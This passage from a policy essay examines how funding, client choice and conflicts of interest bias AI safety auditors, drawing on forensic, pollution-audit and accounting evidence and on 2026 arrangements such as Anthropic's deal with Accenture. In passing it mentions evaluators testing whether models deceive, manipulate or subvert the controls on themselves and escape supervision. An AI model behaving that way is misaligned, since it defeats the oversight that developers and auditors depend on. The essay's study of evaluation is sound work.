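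All the experts then scored the same three main files, which came from real cases. Only four guessed that the arrangement was a deception. On one of the tests, the PCL-R psychopathy checklist, experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought the defense had. The researchers also compared every possible pair of experts from opposite sides. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which ordinary error would produce less than 3% of the time. Examiners commonly treat a score of 30 or more as a danger sign, so six points could affect what happens to an offender.

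In real trials, a gap like this could arise because lawyers shop for experts who already favour their side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, explain that field studies had found such gaps but could not tell shopping from bias that develops after hiring. The experiment could separate the two because the researchers assigned experts to sides at random. Some participants may have hoped for more work, but a short talk and a flat fee, paid whatever the expert concluded, were enough to produce the bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that the bias comes from a feeling of belonging to the team and from tunnel vision, which gives more weight to evidence for the team's position.

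Experience made no difference to how biased the experts were. When the researchers asked them who was most vulnerable to this bias, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Older experts named younger ones, and those in public service named those in private practice. An AI auditor's sincere assurance that a developer's money hasn't influenced its judgment is therefore weak evidence.

The bias was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which Palo Alto University describes as more structured and less dependent on subjective judgement. If AI auditors behave similarly, they should be most reliable when they count how many questions a model answers correctly, and least reliable when they judge whether a flaw is serious or a safety case is good enough. AI auditing has few settled standards, so many of its important conclusions depend on such judgements.

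AI audits differ from trials in ways that could make bias either less or more of a problem. A trial openly divides people into sides, which probably encourages more loyalty than a developer's request for a frank review. Some AI auditors also took up the work because they fear advanced AI, which may counteract any loyalty to the developer. But a court usually hears from an expert on each side, while nobody hires a second AI auditor to argue that the system is dangerous.

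### The pollution audits of Gujarat

Changing who chooses and pays auditors can make them more truthful, at least where someone can check their work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) showed this in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute had needed an audit every year. The plant hired and paid an auditor, who made three visits, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently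 not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new arrangement in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
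- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges visited without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Accuracy meant agreement with the back-checks.

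Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of the plants that had hired their own auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes in both groups.

Under the old system, the reports were very unreliable. For fine particles in chimney gases, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the legal limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

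The new arrangement reduced these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of the total. But auditors still put 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, while the back-checks put 14% there. The improvement didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme, because audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations under the new one.

The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers measured both groups about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues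 attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was only slightly over.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. When the accuracy pay began a year later, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests the accuracy pay had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Reports had already become more truthful in the first year, when auditors faced no stated penalty for inaccuracy, although they may have feared exclusion from the scheme.

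Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could keep the money without auditing any better. If they were checked but not assigned to companies, a reputation for leniency would still win them business. The renewal condition also supports this argument. The auditor in the invented example had to face a penalty almost as large as the value of all its future work for the client, whereas the gap between the best and worst accuracy pay was only 17,500 rupees, less than half of an average fee. A small reward for accuracy may have been enough in Gujarat because the auditors no longer risked losing a client.

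Accuracy pay is a contingent fee, but it rewards neither a pass nor a fail. It would be hard to copy in AI auditing. The Gujarat auditors measured known substances against a legal limit, and someone else could repeat the measurement at the same outlet a few days later. Two skilled teams attacking the same AI model may find different flaws even if both are careful and honest. The model may also have changed between their tests, and Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Accuracy pay might work for a fixed set of questions that a second examiner can rerun on the same version of the model, but such tests are a small part of what AI auditors do.

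Random assignment and central payment don't require a repeatable measurement, so they probably carry over better to AI audits. But a developer that volunteers for an audit can refuse an auditor it didn't choose, whereas a plant in Gujarat risked closure if it submitted no audit, though roughly three in ten submitted none anyway. The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on bad reports. More truthful AI audits would make systems safer only if customers, insurers or governments similarly acted on bad reports.

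### When reputation keeps auditors honest

DeAngelo argued that having other clients gives an auditor a reason not to give in to any one of them. An auditor that hides something for one client risks the profits it expects from all the others, because they have no use for an auditor the public no longer believes. Those profits act as a kind of bond, which the auditor forfeits if the public finds out. DeAngelo therefore expected large audit firms to be more independent than small ones. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats income spread over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

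In the invented example, the auditor was $90,000 better off hiding a flaw. Suppose it has 20 other clients, each worth $500,000 in future profit, and all of them would leave after a scandal. It then has $10 million to lose, so it will report the flaw if the chance of exposure is above 0.9%. An auditor with only two other such clients has $1 million to lose and will report the flaw only if that chance is above 9%.

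Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found evidence for the reputation argument in the 1996 accounts of 6,747 American companies, all clients of the largest accounting firms. They studied the firms' local offices because a client too small to matter to the whole firm can still matter a great deal to one office. Auditors had warned that 224 of 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow might not survive another year. Auditors often lose clients after issuing such warnings, yet clients that were large relative to the office were more likely to receive one than smaller clients in similar financial health. Reynolds and Francis conclude that auditors are stricter with important clients because a failed audit of a big company brings more publicity and larger lawsuits.

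The study compares large clients with small ones and assumes that auditors treat the small ones objectively, so it would not detect leniency towards all clients. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent the paper to the SEC the year before Enron collapsed, as evidence on a proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting services to the companies they audit.

Arthur Andersen was well known and had many clients, but its reputation didn't prevent its flawed audits of Enron. Moore and colleagues point out that a firm's reputation may matter less to the individual partner, whose career can depend on a single account. Andersen had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled its recommendations on Enron. An unhappy client is also a more immediate and certain problem than a possible lawsuit or scandal.

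Credit-rating agencies also have valuable reputations, and companies that issue bonds commonly pay for their own ratings. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the rated companies. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This is what the renewal condition predicts, and the opposite of what Reynolds and Francis found among accountants. Nobody assigned companies to agencies at random, though, and companies that bring in a lot of business may be harder to rate. Duflo and colleagues also cite work by Griffin and Tang on a single agency's ratings of securities that bundled many debts together. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team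 did.

Researchers disagree about what this mixed record implies for reform. Nelson (2006) argued for trusting the accounting profession and collecting more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was the greater risk. The later Gujarat results favour reform in at least one market. But plants there needed only to submit a report to the regulator, so they had little reason to pay for a reputable auditor. An AI developer that volunteers for an audit usually wants to persuade somebody, and a report from an auditor known for leniency is less persuasive. Developers could lose this reason to avoid lenient auditors if the law requires an audit and nobody reads the report closely.

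Another reason reputation works less well in AI is that there are so few clients. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues named only OpenAI and Anthropic as having established ongoing relationships with outside evaluators. Google DeepMind had worked with some but disclosed less about it, and companies such as Meta and xAI were less consistent. If an auditor of the most advanced systems offends one developer, it therefore has closer to two other possible clients than 20, and it could lose a large share of its market.

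An auditor's chance of being exposed depends on the kind of flaw it misses or plays down. If it misses an easy way round a public model's safeguards, users will probably find it within weeks. If it plays down a weakness in how a developer controls a model that only its own staff use, outsiders may never find out, or may do so only after an accident.

An AI auditor doesn't always lose a client by publishing a critical report. METR publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, and in the same year Anthropic gave a METR team embedded access. But METR is well known, so dropping it would have attracted attention that dropping a more obscure auditor might not.

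## How AI auditors are funded in 2026

METR takes no money from AI companies, so it had no fee to lose when it criticised Anthropic. It does receive other things of value from the companies it examines. Other auditors charge developers or have rules that allow it.

| Auditor | Who pays for its audits | What else developers or their staff provide |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors | Free use of models |
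| Apollo Research | Usually the developer | A place inside the company during embedded audits |
| Transluce | Donors so far, though it may charge fees | Free computing, and donations from developers' employees |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Other business for its parent company |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Access to models before release |

### Donations, fees and taxes

METR's donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED), several foundations, Britain's AI Security Institute and people from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems. It does not accept donations made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. In an earlier fundraising appeal, *FYI*, METR said it was open to such gifts if they made up less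 than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

Transluce accepts money that METR would now turn down. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, allows it to take donations from developers and their employees, and to charge developers for evaluations, but it publishes the share of its revenue from these sources each year. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce had not done any paid evaluations when it updated the policy. It will label any it does as paid and require the developer to do the same.

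In those percentages, Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the donor worked there at the time of the gift. Somebody who left OpenAI last year with a large shareholding would not count, and neither would an outside investor. More than 38% of Transluce's revenue could therefore come from people with a financial interest in AI developers.

Donations from an AI company's employees give the company less control over an auditor than a fee would. The company can end a contract with a single decision, whereas each donor decides separately whether to keep giving. Some donors probably give because they worry about the technology they are building, and would welcome criticism of it. But if they own shares in the company, a damaging report could lower the value of those shares and leave them with less to give, even if they approved of the report.

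Apollo Research thinks that auditors should charge for their work, a view it models on larger, well-established industries. It generally asks its clients for a fair market price, at least until a better arrangement exists. It bans contingent fees and refuses grants and investments from any organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule on grants makes sense because a developer owes an agreed fee once the auditor has done the work, but can withhold the next grant for any reason. An auditor that follows both rules can still hope for another contract from the same developer.

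Taxpayers fund the government institutes, which therefore don't need to please clients or donors but do face other pressures. A government that wants AI companies to build data centres in its country may not welcome a harsh report about one of those companies, and a new government can cut an institute's budget. Where testing is voluntary, an institute also needs developers to keep giving it access to their models.

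### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest funding arrangement also has the most obvious conflict of interest. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would embed evaluators inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Its staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intended.

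Anthropic plans to let these evaluators observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to staff. It also expects them to check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments and to report incidents.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for AI model evaluation. The $2 billion in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is the combined total. Neither investment is a fee for a particular audit, and "capacity" could include software and computing as well as people. Still, the sums are huge for the field. Each company's average of $200 million a year would be enough to employ 400 people at an assumed but plausible $500,000 each. That roughly matches the few hundred safety evaluators who worked at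 nonprofits and government institutes at the start of 2026.

According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet.

Accenture was already one of Anthropic's most important business partners. Under a December 2025 partnership, Anthropic made its coding tool, Claude Code, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. The companies also planned joint products for clients in finance, health care and government. TechInformed reported a programme to train 30,000 Accenture employees. By September 2026, no other customer had a larger deployment of Claude Code.

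Accenture has some bargaining power because Anthropic would not want to lose such a big customer. The joint products are more of a problem, because they give Accenture its own reasons to want Claude to look safe. Suppose a consultancy makes $20 million a year in profit from installing a developer's models for clients, and news of a serious flaw cuts that profit by 1% for a year. Reporting the flaw would cost the consultancy $200,000, more than the $60,000 in reputation that the auditor in the earlier example gained. The consultancy would be better off staying silent even if the developer were certain to renew its contract.

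But a consultancy that installs a model at a bank will also share the blame if the model leaks customers' data. It has good reason to look hard for flaws and get the developer to fix them, but much less reason to publish them. With an auditor like Accenture, a report that plays down or omits flaws therefore seems a bigger danger than a shallow search. Accenture's dependence on Claude is also limited, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before the one with Anthropic.

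Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice. That seems right, since a small nonprofit is unlikely to know what happens when a bank gives Claude to thousands of its staff. But Accenture gets this knowledge from commercial work that also gives it an interest in the result.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, a group of research organisations published an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It calls for evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with those companies, and that accept no reward contingent on their findings. Accenture would not meet the second condition, because it does other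 significant business with Anthropic. The letter also calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after they reach unflattering conclusions.

### Free computing and continued access

An auditor that refuses fees may still rely on a developer for computing. METR uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for their models. In its fundraising appeal, METR gave this free access as one example of why it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several developers were providing access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating their models.

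Free computing for the audit itself is mostly good, because testing costs less and the auditor can afford to search for longer, but free computing for the auditor's other work gives the developer more influence over the auditor. Suppose an auditor's research depends on free model use that would cost $1 million to replace. If reporting a flaw earns the auditor reputation worth $60,000, it loses on average by reporting when there is more than a 6% chance that doing so will end the free use. The developer could remove most of this problem by guaranteeing the research access for a fixed period, whatever the audit concludes.

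Auditors can buy ordinary use of a released model, but only the developer can let them examine an unreleased one, and that access has no market price. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes an arrangement in which access is almost the only reward. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, which begins in early December. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace.

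In the pilot, Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Its staff can use at least one internal OpenAI model and can read models' raw reasoning. OpenAI must approve each team member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

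The two organisations also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore probably be finishing its first report while it negotiates the terms of the second assessment. A harsh first report could make that negotiation harder, which no rule about fees would prevent.

Transluce has some protection against retaliation by OpenAI. It will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These measures would make it embarrassing for OpenAI to punish Transluce in an obvious way. They would offer less protection if OpenAI made a second agreement slightly narrower than Transluce had hoped, because OpenAI could give many innocent reasons for doing so.

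### Jobs, offices and friendships

Rules about an organisation's income don't cover what its staff hope to earn later. Developers hire people with the same skills as nonprofit testers and pay them far more. Suppose a tester could earn an extra $500,000 a year by moving to the developer, and a harsh report has a 10% chance of ending that prospect. A harsh report then lowers the tester's expected income by $50,000 a year, even if the tester's employer has never taken money from the developer.

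Hoping for a job with a developer can make testers lenient, but it may also make them search harder, because finding a subtle flaw is an excellent way to impress the developer's safety team. The same testers may be less keen to publish the flaw in a way that embarrasses a future boss. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes protocols for these assessments that cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". In other fields, a cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an organisation and its overseer.

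Embedded auditors also spend much more time with the people whose work they judge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to place six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and use by OpenAI's staff. Apollo and OpenAI have already done several research projects together, including one that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing such behaviour.

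This history will save the team time working out how OpenAI operates, but it also means that some of them may be assessing the work of colleagues they like. In the experiment with forensic experts, a flat fee and a talk of only 15 minutes, compared with four months here, were enough to shift people's scores. However, the talk told those experts whose side they were on, while Apollo's staff are there to find problems. No experiment seems to show which effect is stronger among embedded AI auditors.

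### The conflict rules in AEF-1

Several auditors have adopted a common standard for dealing with conflicts like these: AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's list of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. According to the Forum's letter, its early uses include METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 and an evaluation by Transluce. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows AEF-1 and adds its own practices, such as keeping some test questions private.

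The standard's main rules on conflicts are these:

- Section 2.2 requires that the developer under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".

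Evaluators also complete a checklist, which includes whether any staff on the evaluation work for the developer or its direct competitors at the same time. Apart from the rule against control, AEF-1's rules on conflicts mainly require evaluators to disclose them, so an evaluator with a serious conflict can often comply by describing it.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these rules have many gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical brother and sister who found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation with a grant from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

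The job offer is the easiest part to check against the standard's text. Somebody who is only discussing a job does not "simultaneously work" for the developer, so "No" is an accurate answer to the checklist's question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR answered "No" while one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. But METR disclosed the talks in the assessment's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The general rule in Section 2.4, which covers any relevant potential conflict, worked in this case even though the checklist's question was too narrow.

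It worked less well in another of Bak-Coleman's examples. A researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR received credit for work on the Frontier Risk Report, which evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. The general rule arguably required METR to disclose it, but evaluators have to decide what counts as a potential conflict, and a direct question would leave less room for doubt. Scientific journals commonly set a disclosure period. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman seems clearly right that AEF-1 should include a similar question, which would add almost no work for evaluators.

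Bak-Coleman also objects that section 2.2 forbids control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them.

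An auditor funded by a developer's competitor has a reason to be too harsh on that developer. If Anthropic partly owned an auditor, a clean report on OpenAI from that auditor would therefore be more reassuring, and a critical one less damning. But developers that invest in each other's auditors could each go easy on the other and expect the same in return. The Forum's letter is stricter than section 2.2 because it opposes ownership or governance of embedded evaluators by frontier AI companies in general, which would include competitors. It doesn't specify how small a shareholding would be acceptable.

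Transluce's policy has a similar gap. At a minimum, Transluce removes people from an evaluation if they have a significant financial interest in the developer, including one held through a spouse or dependant. That minimum does not cover the brother who has just given his shares to his sister. Any such list has to leave out some relationships, but his conflict of interest is fairly clear.

Bak-Coleman's criticism that AEF-1 can't deal with the prospect of future access is harder to answer by improving the form. Almost every auditor wants to be invited back, so if the form asked about this, nearly all would have to answer "Yes" and readers would learn little. The Forum's letter instead asks developers to shield evaluators from retaliation, but a standard for evaluators cannot require developers to do so.

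### Does donors' money compromise an auditor?

Bak-Coleman's earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), maps the connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which pay for organisations that call themselves independent evaluators. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, for example, had previously advised OpenAI on policy and directed AI grants at a charity. Many of the charities are part of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do the most good and has given heavily to work on AI risk.

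Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies being evaluated were BP and Shell, and the evaluators were funded by a charity with ties to the oil industry. This comparison seems to fit a test in METR's conflict policy, which requires staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test covers the staff who work on an assessment. Bak-Coleman extends it to donors, which is fair because readers may care as much about who pays for a report as about who writes it.

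Bak-Coleman argues that the funding structure matters more than any individual's intentions, and that an auditor also needs to look independent to the public. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and that former employees have sold theirs or changed their minds about the industry. These replies would matter a lot if the worry were about personal enrichment. A donor who has given shares away no longer gets richer when their price rises, although the charity that holds them does.

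The comparison with oil is weaker in one way. Many people pay for AI safety work because they think AI could be catastrophic, and an auditor who wanted to please them would exaggerate the danger. Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity "crank claims", would presumably still be concerned. Donors can also influence which questions auditors study. If most donors fear a loss of control, there will be more money for testing whether a model can escape its developer's supervision than for testing whether it gives worse medical advice to poor patients.

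Bak-Coleman shows that the connections exist, but not that they have changed any particular finding. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence against the idea that METR's donors want silence, but it is not very strong because nobody knows what METR would have written with different donors.

### Refusing a developer's money

METR says independent funding is crucial to its freedom to choose research questions and helps keep its work accurate. Donations also let an auditor reject a bad contract. If a developer insists on a narrow scope or won't let the auditor talk to staff, a firm that relies on audit fees may have to accept those terms, whereas METR can work on something else.

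Readers can understand an auditor's refusal of fees without studying a contract. To understand a fee, they would need to know its form, its size relative to the auditor's income and the chance of renewal, and contracts are usually confidential. This simplicity is useful to readers even if refusing fees has only a modest effect on what auditors write.

Somebody still has to pay for the work. Apollo's pilot took six people four months, or about 500 working days, which would cost about $1 million at the $2,000 a day used in the earlier invented example. If the auditor refuses payment, its donors are funding a service for a rich company that might have been willing to buy it. Fee income also grows with demand, while an auditor funded by donations has to raise more money before it can take on more audits.

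Donations can be unreliable too. One commenter replying to METR's appeal praised its work but suggested that individual effective altruists give elsewhere, partly because METR had shown that it could raise money from other sources. Small auditors that charge developers may not be more secure. An article in Tech Policy Press calls the funding of independent assessors "brittle and unsustainable", because many are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

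METR's stricter rule on donations may also have become expensive. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic provided 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025, which suggests that METR could be giving up a lot of money by refusing gifts from such donors. In return, METR avoids relying on donations from the staff of a company whose risk reports it reviews.

Refusing payment probably hurts auditors most in hiring. METR needs people who understand how developers train their most advanced models, and those people could usually work for a developer instead. In its appeal, METR named hiring as the main limit on how much research it could publish, and wrote that fundraising constrained its hiring as pay at AI companies soared. An independent auditor that can't afford such people may miss flaws they would have found. Accenture's $1 billion could make hiring harder for the nonprofits, since Faculty will presumably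 want many of the same specialists.

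## Who else could pay or choose the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor decides how much to pay it and whether to hire it again. Someone else could take over one of these decisions and leave the other with the developer. In the earlier invented example, reporting a flaw cost the auditor $90,000 on average, because the developer might not hire it again. That loss would stay the same if a public fund paid the same fees but the developer still chose the auditor. It would disappear if the developer kept paying but had no say in who audited it next.

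In this example, preventing the developer from choosing its auditor does more for candour than having someone else pay the fee. The payer still matters, because the budget limits how long the auditor can search. An outside payer that paid as little as the plants in Gujarat did would probably get equally shallow work.

A developer that can't choose its auditor may still have some control over the audit. It could limit the audit to a single model or end the work after an awkward early finding. The table shows who would normally hold each of these powers.

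| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the auditor | Who sets the scope | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays model | Developer | Developer | Developer and auditor, by contract | Developer |
| Pooled fund | Developers, through a levy | Fund | Fund | Fund |
| Assignment | Usually the developer, at a set fee | Regulator or a lottery | Regulator | Regulator |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Government | Institute, within the access it gets | Government, or a developer that withdraws access |
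| Liability insurance | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer | Developer, from a licensed list | Verifier, under public standards | Developer, or a regulator that removes the licence |

Brundage and colleagues list alternative sources of payment in an appendix to their January 2026 paper: insurers, pools of money run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, industry-wide levies, and mixtures of these. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, because it would reward auditors for judging risk accurately instead of for satisfying a client. But they call for research rather than recommend a model, because they say there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work and it is unclear which would suit AI best.

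That caution seems right, since even the Gujarat experiment didn't test payment and choice separately. Brundage and colleagues are firmer about choice and recommend standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Business customers seem the least promising of these options for funding audits. A bank that uses a model benefits from an audit whether or not it helped pay for it, so each customer would prefer that others pay. Customers also care more about errors the model makes in their work than about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

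### A levy into a pooled fund

Anthropic has said it would prefer a pooled fund to paying its evaluator directly. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed one in Tech Policy Press in 2025. Each leading AI company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would decide which auditors qualify and which methods they may use, then select and pay them. An auditor that worked with only one company would have to stop auditing it after a set period.

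If the contributions are annual, as seems intended, $50 million would pay for 25,000 days of work a year at the earlier example's rate of $2,000 a day. That is about 50 times the size of Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI. The $50 million is a quarter of what Anthropic expects to invest in an average year of its partnership with Accenture, so the levy looks affordable.

A fund like this would stop any one developer from rewarding or punishing its auditor. But if contributions were voluntary, the fund's managers would have a reason to keep developers happy. If one company provided 40% of the budget, for example, the managers could send it gentler auditors without being asked, because a harsh report might lead it to stop contributing. A law requiring developers to contribute would remove most of this pressure.

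A compulsory levy would do less to protect findings that embarrass every contributor, such as evidence that a safety method they all use doesn't work. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to take advice from industry, and companies might all give the same advice on such a question.

The fund would also be the auditors' only big customer. An auditor that offends one developer today can still work for the others, but one that the fund's managers considered unreasonable might not find other work. If the managers thought a risk was far-fetched, nobody would get paid to look into it. Setting aside some of the money for questions that auditors choose themselves would partly address this.

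Funding alone wouldn't give an auditor access to a company. Koivula and Tlaie want auditors to have sufficient access and a protected channel for reporting interference, and they want sanctions against companies that retaliate. A voluntary fund could impose few sanctions beyond expelling the company, which would then no longer have to pay its contribution.

### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

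A regulator could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one at random to each developer, set the fee and the minimum scope, and allow dismissal only for misconduct. The developer could still pay, but would gain nothing from knowing which auditors are lenient. In the earlier example, where three of the ten auditors were lenient, random assignment made a pass informative again and raised the customer's belief in the system's safety to 89%.

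Developers would reasonably want protection against an auditor with poor security or ties to a rival. The regulator could let each developer reject a few names, much as lawyers in some countries can reject jurors. If a developer with an unsafe system rejected two strict auditors, three of the remaining eight would be lenient, and a pass would still raise the customer's belief that the system is safe to 86%. If the developer could reject all seven strict auditors, only the lenient ones would remain, and a pass would again leave the customer's belief unchanged.

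Random assignment could make auditors more candid but less thorough. Part of the $60,000 an auditor gains from a reported flaw comes from the new clients that a good reputation attracts, and it would attract none if a lottery assigned all the work. If the value of a reported flaw fell below $40,000, an auditor on a fixed fee would do only the minimum the regulator required.

The regulator could respond by requiring more days of testing, or by giving auditors who did well in back-checks more tickets in the draw. Extra tickets would reward good work without giving the developer any say in the choice. However, back-checks require a second examiner to repeat the work, which is often hard in AI.

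A lottery also has to match auditors to jobs, since a team of biologists may know little about how a company monitors its internal coding agents. Separate lists for each speciality would help, but there are so few auditors that some lists might contain only two or three names.

Changing auditors frequently is also expensive. At the earlier costs of $200,000 for a first audit and $150,000 for each later one, five years with the same auditor would cost $800,000, while a new auditor every year would cost $1 million. A regulator could instead assign each auditor for a single five-year term that nobody can renew or cut short. The auditor would then have no further contract to hope for, although it could still become friendly with the people it audits over five years.

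### Direct government funding

When a government institute audits a developer, officials decide what to examine and the developer can't dismiss them, though it may be able to refuse them access. These institutes vary a lot in size. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has far less.

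A publicly funded auditor doesn't need fees, but national priorities can influence the scope of its audits. Brundage and colleagues note that governments often specialise in risks that match those priorities and their own security expertise. An institute with roots in national security will probably test whether a model can help with a cyberattack before it tests whether the model encourages self-harm. Governments also publish little about their assessments, although the British institute shares more than most.

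The terms of public funding can cause problems of their own. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the section setting out the Center's duties would have expired three years after enactment, so its leaders would soon have had to ask Congress to renew it.

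Under the same draft, the Center would have needed a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no government could have used that information to regulate the developer. The Center would have had no commercial reason to soften its findings, but it might have been unable to publish the evidence for them.

The draft did separate payment from choice in one respect, because it allowed the Center to recover its costs by charging fees to large developers, even though they had not chosen it as their supervisor.

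### Payment by liability insurers

Inspection and insurance have long been linked. According to Tech Policy Press, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the law should require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on an assessment of how dangerous a model is. The developer would pay the premium, and the insurer could choose and pay the auditor and decide what it should examine.

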